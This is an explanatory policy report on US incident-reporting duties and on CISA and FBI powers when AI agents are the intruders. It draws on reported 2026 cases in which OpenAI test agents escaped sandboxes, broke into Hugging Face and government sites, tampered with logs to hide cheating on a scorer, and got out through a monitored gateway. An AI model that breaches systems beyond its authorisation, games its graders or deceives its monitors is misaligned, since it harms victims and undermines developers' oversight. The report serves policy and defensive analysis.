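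Some narrower duties also apply only to the company that held the data or ran the system. Defense contractors must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about an incident affecting systems that hold protected defense information. All fifty states require companies to notify people after certain breaches of their personal data, and California gives companies 30 days to do so.

### State laws that put the duty on developers

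California's SB 53 is the first US law to make AI developers report incidents involving their own models. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models. The law calls these frontier models, and they need not be on the market. It defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

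- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, if this results in "death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

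A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition expressly mentions a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. California's legislators had AI-run intrusions in mind, but only extremely destructive ones. If a model copied a company's source code, the harm would normally be far below the threshold.

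Deception is the only item on the list that could apply when nobody has been harmed. But the law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so that a developer can test whether its model lies without reporting each lie.

Under SB 53, the developer's report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to pass it to the victim. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests, though the office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. A company might therefore never learn that a model had entered its systems, even if the developer fully complied with the law.

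New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline. From January 1, 2027, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, and it too counts a loss of control only if it causes "death or bodily injury."

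An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have fit the Hugging Face case much better. The text that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced this definition with one modelled on California's. Companies can follow a single set of terms more easily, but the amendments removed the wording that best described an uninstructed break-in.

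Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might find an intrusion that a developer had overlooked, but only by searching the raw records of test runs, which is a much bigger job than checking whether a company has followed its written procedures.

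### The rules applied to Hugging Face

Hugging Face had few clear legal duties in the United States to report the July intrusion. CIRCIA's rule was not in force, and Hugging Face is not a federal agency and had no publicly traded shares. SB 53 did not apply to it as a victim, because the law concerns a developer's own models. The company's report to law enforcement and its public notice of July 16 went further than these rules required.

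State laws on personal data may have required Hugging Face to give notice of the intrusion. The company did not know at first whether the intruder had reached customer data, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. It later found that agents had accessed five customer datasets, and they had also used several users' credentials. Any duty to notify depends on what the datasets contained and what the credentials opened, because most state laws cover only particular kinds of information, such as identity numbers or a login with its password.

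Hugging Face would probably have had to report the intrusion under CIRCIA if the 2024 proposed rule had been in force. The company very likely belongs to the information technology sector because of its hosting business, and it is probably too big to count as a small business. The theft of private code and cloud credentials also looks like a serious enough loss of confidentiality to require a report. If the 72 hours had begun no later than the company's public notice, CISA would have had a report by July 19. That was a day before anyone connected the intrusion with OpenAI, so the report could have described an autonomous agent but not named its operator.

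### The rules applied to OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had broken into some of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The proposed CIRCIA rule might therefore have required OpenAI, as a victim of its own models, to report the intrusion into its systems by about July 22, three days after its monitoring tool raised the alarm. If the agents had harmed only Hugging Face, OpenAI would not have had even this duty.

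No federal reporting rule in force that July clearly covered OpenAI. It was not a federal agency or a listed company, and nothing suggests that the agents reached protected defense information. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. The remaining law, SB 53, applied to OpenAI as a developer if the intrusion was a critical safety incident.

Three of SB 53's four categories are easy to rule out because nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth, which covers deception, is much harder to rule out. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told senators that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, since it designed ExploitGym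 to test whether agents could exploit software, not to get them to deceive their developer.

OpenAI could answer that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer, which is not obviously one of its "controls or monitoring". It could also argue that escaping a sandbox through a software flaw involves no deception. OpenAI says the falsification it observed did not affect its monitors' logs. SB 53 also does not define how much a risk must grow for the increase to be material.

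The case for reporting seems somewhat stronger. Hundreds of agents had cooperated in a real attack, and some had disguised what they were doing, which is strong evidence that a larger autonomous attack had become more likely. But a company could dispute this in good faith, which is a weakness in a rule that relies on companies to report themselves. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on July 20, its report was due by August 4. OpenAI made a public statement on July 21, but that was not a report to the Office of Emergency Services, and outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

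### Ohm's testimony and the missing duty

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or when hostile actors exploit them, according to a Taiwanese account of the hearing, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). His claim is nearly true even if state law is included, since California requires a report on stolen model weights only when the theft leads to injury or death.

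Ohm's statement, at least in that account, concerns attacks on a model. In July, OpenAI's models were the intruders, and nobody had hacked or exploited them. The gap for that situation is at least as wide, and Senator Ruben Gallego complained at the same hearing that companies have no obligation to report rogue models. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm's testimony also used the Hugging Face attack as an example of how AI agents are "exposing gaps in the legal frameworks" that protect people and infrastructure.

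The hearing's witnesses said more about liability than about reporting. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, wanted Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties, LaCasse reports. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make leading AI companies report incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

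Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers do not know how many incidents there are, because many may never become public, Liu reports. In another case that supports this concern, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said that OpenAI had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the incident.

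OpenAI argued in its defence that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models. That is partly fair, because agents do many things that nobody asked for, and a duty to report all of them would overwhelm CISA with trivial reports. Fortune also reports that the founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thinks the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. But a break-in is easier to define than misbehaviour in general. Federal law already has a workable concept of unauthorised access, and a reporting rule could use it without settling whether the model was deceptive or the developer negligent.

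The European Union has gone further, though its rules also have gaps. A code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki posts don't fit neatly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face looks much closer to a security breach.

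A better argument against a strict duty is that it might discourage developers from looking for intrusions. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an intrusion, a company that never searches its old records never has to report. Anthropic searched its records even though no law required it to. A rule that punished late reports but not a failure to search would treat Anthropic worse than a less careful competitor. Legislators could avoid this by requiring developers to keep and review records of tests that might have reached the internet.

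### Notification when governments were the victims

A break-in at an Australian government website shows how notification can go wrong when a developer has no fixed procedure. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on health spending and drug subsidies for Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August. It told the government on September 10 by emailing a general inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

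The intrusion probably happened in June, the month given by Johnson, Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, and Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. However, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as July 18.

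OpenAI therefore knew about the break-in for between ten days and six weeks before it sent the email. It gave the government details of the weakness the agent had found, but officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on September 22, twelve days after the email. Albanese announced the breach two days later, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and called the way the company had informed the government unacceptable. Gibson reports that OpenAI has conceded it handled the matter badly.

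The damage was small, since the portal held aggregate figures and the government found that the agent had accessed no personal information. The delay would have been far more dangerous if the weakness had exposed medical records, because others could have exploited it in the meantime. Australian agencies had not detected the intrusion either, and Albanese said an inquiry would look into why.

US law would not have made OpenAI act any faster if the portal had belonged to a US agency, because OpenAI would have had no federal reporting deadline. The agency would have had to inform CISA within one hour of its security staff identifying the problem. If nobody had noticed the intrusion, that hour might not have started until the day somebody opened the general inbox.

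On September 25, as part of a review of its models' unexpected behaviour, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two SEC websites and data from the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, reached nonpublic information or changed anything there. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) also lists the Education Department as a target, though the word "infiltrated" in its title seems too strong for what OpenAI described at the SEC.

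Outside researchers searching public records of web requests found a more aggressive attempt on the Education Department. Their report for the nonprofit research lab Transluce, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), reports that agents tried a basic SQL injection, which hides a database command inside an ordinary request, against the department's civil rights data site. The attempt failed, and the researchers saw no access to nonpublic information in the records they examined. They also found agents using other government websites in ways that sometimes broke the sites' stated policies.

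The attempt came on June 17, among more than 200,000 requests, and Transluce informed the department 100 days later, on September 25. Both dates come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), a second-hand account that broadly agrees with Transluce's own report. After being informed, the department found no effect on its services. Transluce does not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI, so it is uncertain which developer could have warned the department sooner.

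These visits probably did not trigger the agencies' duty to report within one hour, which applies to systems that an intruder may have compromised. Reading public pages too aggressively is usually just a nuisance. But the agencies had to know what the AI agents had tried to judge properly whether the duty applied, and in the Education Department's case, researchers found the explanation by looking through a web archive.

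### Legal protection for voluntary sharing

Because so much reporting is voluntary, companies are more likely to report if they can share information without legal risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 and easily confused with the agency CISA, was meant to provide that protection.

The act allows companies to share two kinds of information for cybersecurity purposes. "Cyber threat indicators" are details that help others recognise or understand an attack, such as a network address, a stolen credential or a method of getting past a security control. "Defensive measures" are ways to detect or stop an attack. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. If it follows the act's procedures, nobody can successfully sue it for sharing. The act also protects companies from antitrust claims when they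 exchange this information with competitors, and exempts what they give the government from public records requests.

Most of the evidence that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared on July 20 would fit these definitions. Some of the act's categories refer to "malicious" activity, which awkwardly describes a model trying to pass a test, but the category for methods of defeating a security control doesn't require malice.

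The protection is weaker for information that only a developer has. A model's full transcript contains commands that would count as threat indicators, but it may also contain the researchers' instructions and the model's reasoning about the test. Staff messages, such as the June 27 advice to let an earlier run continue, would help explain the intrusion but would not help anyone detect the next one. A cautious lawyer might withhold all of this. The act also protects only the sharing itself, so it would not stop Hugging Face from suing OpenAI over the break-in. Nor does it require OpenAI to share anything.

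A company that voluntarily reports to CISA may also be able to keep the information it submits from public disclosure through the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, as Mascellino notes. This removes one reason not to report, but a developer worried about lawsuits would still have others.

The 2015 act was in force on December 8, 2026, but would expire on December 11 unless Congress extended it. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the act had survived on short extensions and had lapsed a handful of times in two years. A stopgap bill had set the December date (DiMolfetta, September 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A House spending bill introduced on December 8 would move the expiration to March 19, 2027.

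The act has broad support. Three dozen business groups, citing AI threats, asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*), and the Trump administration has repeatedly called for a renewal of several years. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Matishak reports that Paul is leaving the chair and that Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, will probably take over in 2027.

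Companies could still legally share threat information after a lapse, and they could rely on contracts and other legal protections. But their lawyers would have to review each disclosure more carefully, which would delay it. If OpenAI had needed a week of legal review before it told Hugging Face about the credentials, Hugging Face would have spent that week investigating without knowing who the intruder was.

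## What CISA does when an AI system is the intruder

CISA can offer help to almost any victim of an AI-run intrusion, but it can give orders only to civilian federal agencies. A private victim can decline its help, and so can the developer whose model broke in. CISA also published two nonbinding documents in late 2026. Joint guidance in October covered agents that exceed their instructions, and an alert on November 30 covered attackers who use AI agents as tools.

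### How a case moves through CISA

Suppose a city water utility finds thousands of failed logins from a single night, and two servers where someone has switched off the security software. The utility doesn't have to report this to CISA because the CIRCIA rule hasn't taken effect, but it fills in the agency's reporting form anyway. The November changes to the form should help CISA's analysts rank reports by urgency and notice attacks that might be linked, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). Finding these links matters because one person with an AI tool can attack many organisations in the same night, and each may see only a minor incident.

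Mascellino notes that the form's technical categories come from ATT&CK, the nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques. These categories probably won't reveal an AI agent, since CISA itself believes agents use the same techniques as people. The timing of the commands would be better evidence.

CISA then offers help. The Homeland Security Act allows it to provide technical assistance and incident response "upon request", so the utility decides whether anyone from CISA sees its network. If the utility agrees, analysts can examine its logs, copies of its disks and any programs the intruder left behind. They can also compare their findings with other reports and advise the utility on how to remove the intruder. Some companies prefer a private security firm, whose findings may be easier for their lawyers to keep confidential.

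CISA can also use what it learns from the utility to protect others. It can contact utilities that use the same vulnerable software or publish an alert without naming the victim, but private recipients may ignore the warning.

Civilian federal agencies have less choice. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, can issue binding operational directives, which set standing requirements such as deadlines for security updates. For urgent threats, the secretary can issue an emergency directive, sometimes within hours. On December 13, 2020, for example, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect SolarWinds network management software, which Russian intelligence had tampered with, and to report back by noon the next day. The law requires a known or reasonably suspected threat, weakness or incident, but it does not require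 the threat to be human.

| What CISA can do | Legal basis | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Help a victim investigate and recover | Homeland Security Act | A victim outside the federal government has to request it |
| Warn other organisations | Homeland Security Act | Private companies and states need not act on the warning |
| Search civilian agencies' networks for intruders without asking first | The 2014 act, as Congress amended it in 2021 | No equivalent power over private networks |
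| Order agencies to repair or disconnect systems | The 2014 act | Civilian federal agencies only |
| Subpoena the identity of a vulnerable system's owner | Homeland Security Act, as Congress amended it in 2021 | Basic customer details only |

CISA's directives do not cover national security systems, state governments, Congress or the courts. They can affect a private company that runs a system for a civilian agency, because the agency must make sure the system complies. If OpenAI hosted a model for the Education Department, for instance, a directive could cover that service but not the separate machines on which OpenAI tests new models.

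CISA has also written standard procedures for intrusions into civilian agencies. It intends its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) to improve coordination between affected organisations and to build a catalogue of incidents. The incident playbook applies to confirmed malicious activity, but responders would almost certainly treat an unexplained intrusion as malicious until they learned otherwise.

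If Hugging Face had asked for help in July, CISA could have analysed the company's logs and asked AI developers whether they recognised the credentials or host name found there. CISA might then have identified OpenAI a few days sooner, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to search its records or stop its tests.

### The narrow subpoena power

CISA's internet scans sometimes find a system with a dangerous weakness, such as a controller for industrial pumps that anyone can reach. CISA may know only the system's network address, so Congress allowed it to subpoena the internet provider for the customer's identity. CISA can then warn the owner.

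CISA's subpoena power has tight limits. It covers only systems related to critical infrastructure, not personal devices such as phones and home computers. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems, and CISA can ask only for basic subscriber information, such as a name, an address and how long the person has been a customer. It must coordinate with the Justice Department, and it must notify the owner within seven days of receiving the information. If the provider refuses, the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

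This subpoena power would hardly help CISA trace an AI agent. In the Hugging Face case, CISA might have obtained the name of the Modal customer whose program the agents used, but only if that program had some connection to critical infrastructure, which seems doubtful. CISA could not have demanded the logs on the customer's machine, which were the valuable evidence, or OpenAI's transcripts, prompts or staff messages. The separate subpoena power in CIRCIA applies only to victims. If a developer will not cooperate, CISA has to leave the matter to the FBI and prosecutors, who can seek evidence through the courts.

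### The November alert on agentic offensive frameworks

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is a short alert about tools whose AI agents automate stages of an attack. Its examples are Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. By November 2026, CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

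CISA sees speed and scale as the main change. Attackers can target more organisations and try more ways into each one, but they still use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses. An attacker who once had time to try two or three ways into the water utility might now have agents try dozens, and do the same at other utilities that night.

Other governments describe the threat similarly. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany, and Canada's cyber centre contributed to CISA's alert. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled its alert "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster". This agreement is reassuring, but the agencies share information and read the same reports from companies such as Google and Microsoft, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

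The scale of the problem is unclear. A CISA spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. CISA also did not say how many incidents there were, what share of attacks succeeded or how it recognised the tools. "Numerous" could mean a dozen cases or several hundred. Greig lists recent incidents at several federal departments, including Defense and the Treasury, but does not tie them to AI agents.

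Much of the advice is about leaving attackers fewer openings:

- Keep systems off the internet where possible, and install security updates promptly.
- Use login methods that do not depend on a password someone could steal with a fake website.
- Give each account and program only the access it needs.
- Divide the network so that an intruder who enters one part cannot easily reach the rest.

CISA recommends looking for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. It also tells organisations to copy their logs to a separate, protected system.

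The advice on containment is more specific to fast attacks. Before an incident, organisations should decide who may act, and should approve and test the actions. At the water utility, a night technician might have standing permission to disconnect the remote access server without asking the director first. Staff should also practise saving disks, files and the contents of computer memory quickly, before repairs destroy them. Eddy (2026) summed up the alert in the title *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

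None of this is mandatory, even for federal agencies. For security updates, however, CISA refers readers to Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which ranks updates by risk and is mandatory for civilian agencies. Private companies can use the same ranking voluntarily.

The alert concerns human attackers, whom CISA calls "cyber threat actors". Most of its advice would work equally well against a model that had escaped a test. But the alert leaves out a remedy that exists only for an escaped model. A victim who can work out which developer is responsible can call them and have the test stopped.

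### The October guidance on uninstructed agents

On May 1, 2026, before the summer's escapes, CISA announced joint guidance for organisations adopting AI agents. According to CISA's notice, it recommends limiting agents' autonomy, restricting their access to sensitive data and monitoring them continuously. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with CISA, the NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber centres. They also suggested that organisations consider lower-risk alternatives for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. The guidance was for organisations that bring agents into their own networks, and after the escapes the US agencies needed to advise developers too.

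In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISSI. News coverage could make this look like two documents, because Johnson reported on it on October 16 as sandbox guidance from CISA, the NSA and CAISSI, while NSA (2026) announced it on October 20 as ten practices for handling incidents. Johnson's quotations match its text word for word, and the NSA's announcement links to a file dated October 16.

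#### What counts as an incident

The guidance introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents have taken significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that did not go that far but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of it. Neither requires harm to anyone outside the company. The NSA's announcement describes incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance is the better authority.

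Under the longer definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident well before July, because its agents had reached the internet by May 26 against the company's rules. The failed attempt on May 8 looks like a near-miss.

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The paper's definition of a control incident therefore excludes a criminal's use of hidden instructions to hijack a company's agent, as well as an attack with a tool like Artex. Claude's attack on a real company with the same name as its fictional target is a less clear case. The paper lists the exploitation of a weakness "introduced by human error" as a possible control incident, so this attack probably qualifies, though Anthropic could argue that Claude was trying to follow its instructions.

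The paper distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face intrusion was both. The term "control incident" gives developers a category that PPD-41 lacks, but it carries no legal duties.

#### The ten practices

The practices follow the usual course of incident response, from preparation to reporting. They build on existing work such as NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), so most of the headings would look familiar to any security team. The main difference is that the intruder may be the organisation's own software.

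**Prepare.** Practice 1 is to design and implement technical controls. Much of it is ordinary security, such as limiting each agent's access to what its task requires. Other parts, such as giving agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of their task, would make little sense against an outside attacker. Developers should also restrict communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, use each machine only once, which would make it harder for agents to build a message board like the one at OpenAI.

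Practice 1 also says that, where possible, agents should reach only approved network destinations, through a gateway that the developer monitors. An agent can escape through the gateway itself, as happened with OpenAI's Artifactory server. The guidance seems to account for this risk, because it tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. It also asks developers to watch for routes by which someone could copy a model's weights or run the model without monitoring.

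Practice 2 is to prepare staff and the organisation to respond. Drills are standard, but developers should now rehearse incidents that their own agents cause. They should also set criteria for the severity of incidents and near-misses. Common severity scores are left for future work, and until they exist, two companies could rate the same escape quite differently. Developers should also have a channel through which outsiders can report a suspected incident. Hugging Face could have sent its clues through such a channel.

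The paper also recommends independent auditors. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. That criticism is only partly fair to OpenAI, which also had CrowdStrike check its Hugging Face findings.

The detection practices are to monitor for unexpected activity (practice 3) and to validate and secure the monitors (practice 4). Ordinary security teams also protect their logs, but they rarely have to worry that the program they are testing will alter those logs, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do.

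Painter, METR's president, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people cannot read so much data. Johnson interprets the guidance as a warning against relying on AI monitors alone, but the sentence Johnson quotes in support is about testing controls before use, which the guidance says both people and AI systems should do. The concern is still reasonable, since a monitor might share blind spots with the model it watches.

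Practice 5, under "Respond", is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. After an ordinary intrusion, the victim saves its logs and disks. When the intruder is an AI system, the developer also has the model's transcripts, which nobody else can supply.

Practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. A victim can usually only lock an attacker out, but a developer can stop its own test. The difficulty is deciding when. OpenAI's staff faced that decision on June 27 and let the run continue. Johnson reports that the guidance encourages companies to adopt shutdown policies that specify when to take a model or test offline. Such a policy might have ended OpenAI's run, but only if it was specific enough that staff did not have to decide for themselves.

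**Recover.** Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. After an ordinary intrusion, a company mainly needs to know that the intruder is gone and cannot return, but an AI developer plans to restart the software that caused the intrusion, perhaps with the same goal. When OpenAI resumed cyber testing in July, agents reached the internet again the next day. According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to learn the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

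**Report.** Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, practice 9 is to notify the government, and practice 10 is to share information publicly. Under these practices, the source of an intrusion comes forward, whereas most reporting laws rely on the victim. They would address OpenAI's late and clumsy notice to the Australian government. But a developer that ignores them violates no federal rule, and the companies most likely to follow them would probably have disclosed an intrusion anyway. Proposals for binding standards are still before Congress.

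### Whether ordinary security is enough

*CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA considers many of its longstanding practices still critical. There is a good argument for this view, since an agent gains nothing by trying a stolen password ten thousand times if the password alone will not open the account. However fast an intruder works, it cannot get customer records through a program that has no access to them. Many of the summer's intrusions also involved familiar failures, including exposed credentials and weakly isolated test environments.

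The opposing argument is that defenders no longer have time to react. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, part of a defensive campaign the bureau began in December, warns that waiting for the usual approvals may make a response too late. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also cites a security firm's finding that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they entered. Another firm found that attackers begin scanning for a new weakness within 15 minutes of its announcement.

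These figures don't isolate the effect of AI agents. The 29-minute average covers criminal intruders in general and comes from 2025, before CISA and the FBI warned about tools like Artex. It suggests that slow approvals were already a problem. OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, but a human team would have struggled to sustain thousands of attempts through a weekend.

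Faster attacks weaken some defences much more than others. Restricted access and a divided network are in place before an attack, so a faster attacker gains little against them. Security updates are less effective, because few organisations can test and install one in 15 minutes. Any step that needs a person's approval during the attack is even less effective. Updating quickly could not have closed the software flaw that OpenAI's models exploited, because the flaw was previously unknown.

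CISA already accepts much of this argument, since its alert asks organisations to approve containment steps beforehand. Deciding which steps should run automatically is harder. If software cuts off the water utility's remote access whenever it detects a burst of logins, a false alarm could leave operators unable to control their pumps. The FBI suggests that people decide in advance what may run automatically, start with two protections on one service, and check that the service still works after each test. This is sensible, but a small utility may not have staff with time to do it.

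### Staff and leadership

Small organisations are most likely to need CISA's free help, and the agency has fewer people to provide it. *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak, 2026) reports that CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees, a third of its workforce, during Trump's second term. The same article puts the agency's budget cut in the billions, but *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) puts it in the millions, which is more plausible because CISA's entire annual budget was about $3 billion before the cuts.

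No published data show how the cuts have affected CISA's response to intrusions. The agency still handled "numerous" AI-related incidents in 2026 and published its alert. But each investigation takes skilled people, and attackers with AI agents can create new victims much faster than CISA can hire analysts. CISA could use AI agents for some of the analysis, as Hugging Face did, but people would still have to check the results and talk to the victims.

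CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated Michael LoSapio on November 9 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). LoSapio runs information security at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and businesses. A previous nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew earlier in the year after months of delay in the Senate. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February. An acting director can still issue directives, so the vacancy does not reduce CISA's legal powers, but it makes long-term commitments harder. In November, Andersen sent senior staff a memo with priorities that included partnerships and risk assessments (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*), but a new director could soon change them.

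At a Senate hearing on November 19, LoSapio compared CISA to the 911 emergency line and promised to give senators an analysis of the gaps that the cuts had left. He avoided questions about the budget, staffing and his priorities (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). He also denied that the US Capitol came under attack on January 6, 2021.

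*Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to place holds on the nomination after those remarks. A hold signals that a senator objects to a quick vote, and it can delay a nominee but not defeat one. A delay may still be enough to block LoSapio, because Democrats take control of the Senate in January. If the current Senate adjourns for good without voting, Trump will have to nominate LoSapio again or choose someone else.

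## What the FBI does when an AI system is the intruder

The FBI investigates an AI-run intrusion with the same powers it uses against human hackers. Working with prosecutors, it can compel an AI developer to hand over evidence that CISA can only request. Most of the bureau's public statements about AI and hacking in 2026 concerned attackers who use AI agents as tools. As of early December, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have confirmed an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, filed charges, or announced a decision not to file them.

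### From a complaint to a case

A victim can call one of the FBI's 55 field offices or file an online form with the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) quotes a video in which Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, gives victims both options and adds, "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others". Calling is the better choice during an intrusion because IC3 also handles a huge number of complaints about ordinary online scams.

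After receiving a complaint, the FBI decides whether to investigate. Under the attorney general's 2008 guidelines, it can open a full investigation, even without a suspect, when specific facts suggest that a federal crime or a threat to national security has occurred or may occur. Hugging Face's logs, with thousands of hostile commands and evidence of stolen credentials, would easily have met that test in July. With weaker information, agents can open a preliminary investigation, in which they can't use wiretaps or conduct searches that require a warrant.

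The FBI can treat the same intrusion as both a crime and a possible foreign intelligence operation, a combination it emphasises in its September 2026 cyber strategy. This helps in the first days, when nobody knows who the intruder is. If agents suspect a foreign state, they can use national security letters to get basic customer records, or ask a special court to approve secret surveillance. Once the intruder turns out to be an AI system that an American company was testing, most of the justification for those tools disappears, leaving only the criminal case.

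Federal prosecutors usually join early, because agents need them to obtain grand jury subpoenas and search warrants. In a case like Hugging Face's, the prosecutors might come from San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, or from New York, where Hugging Face has its US base. They would consult the Justice Department's computer crime specialists in Washington before charging anyone with hacking.

### What investigators could obtain from an AI developer

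How the FBI can legally obtain the evidence depends on who ran the agent. If the developer ran it in a test, the records are the developer's own business records. If a customer ran it through the developer's service, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 probably protects much of what the customer typed and received, though Congress wrote that law with email and file storage in mind.

| Tool | Who must approve it | If the developer ran the agent | If a customer ran the agent |
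|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Nobody | Whatever the company agrees to share | Very little without the customer's consent, except in emergencies |
| Preservation request | Nobody | The company keeps its records but hands over nothing yet | The company keeps the account's records for 90 days, and agents can renew the request |
| Grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor | Agent logs, written reasoning, lists of model versions, staff messages | The customer's name, payment details, login times and network addresses |
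| Court order for records | A judge, on specific facts showing relevance | Rarely necessary | More detailed records of use, without the content |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | The same records, plus copies of servers and possibly of the model | Prompts, outputs, stored reasoning and uploaded files |

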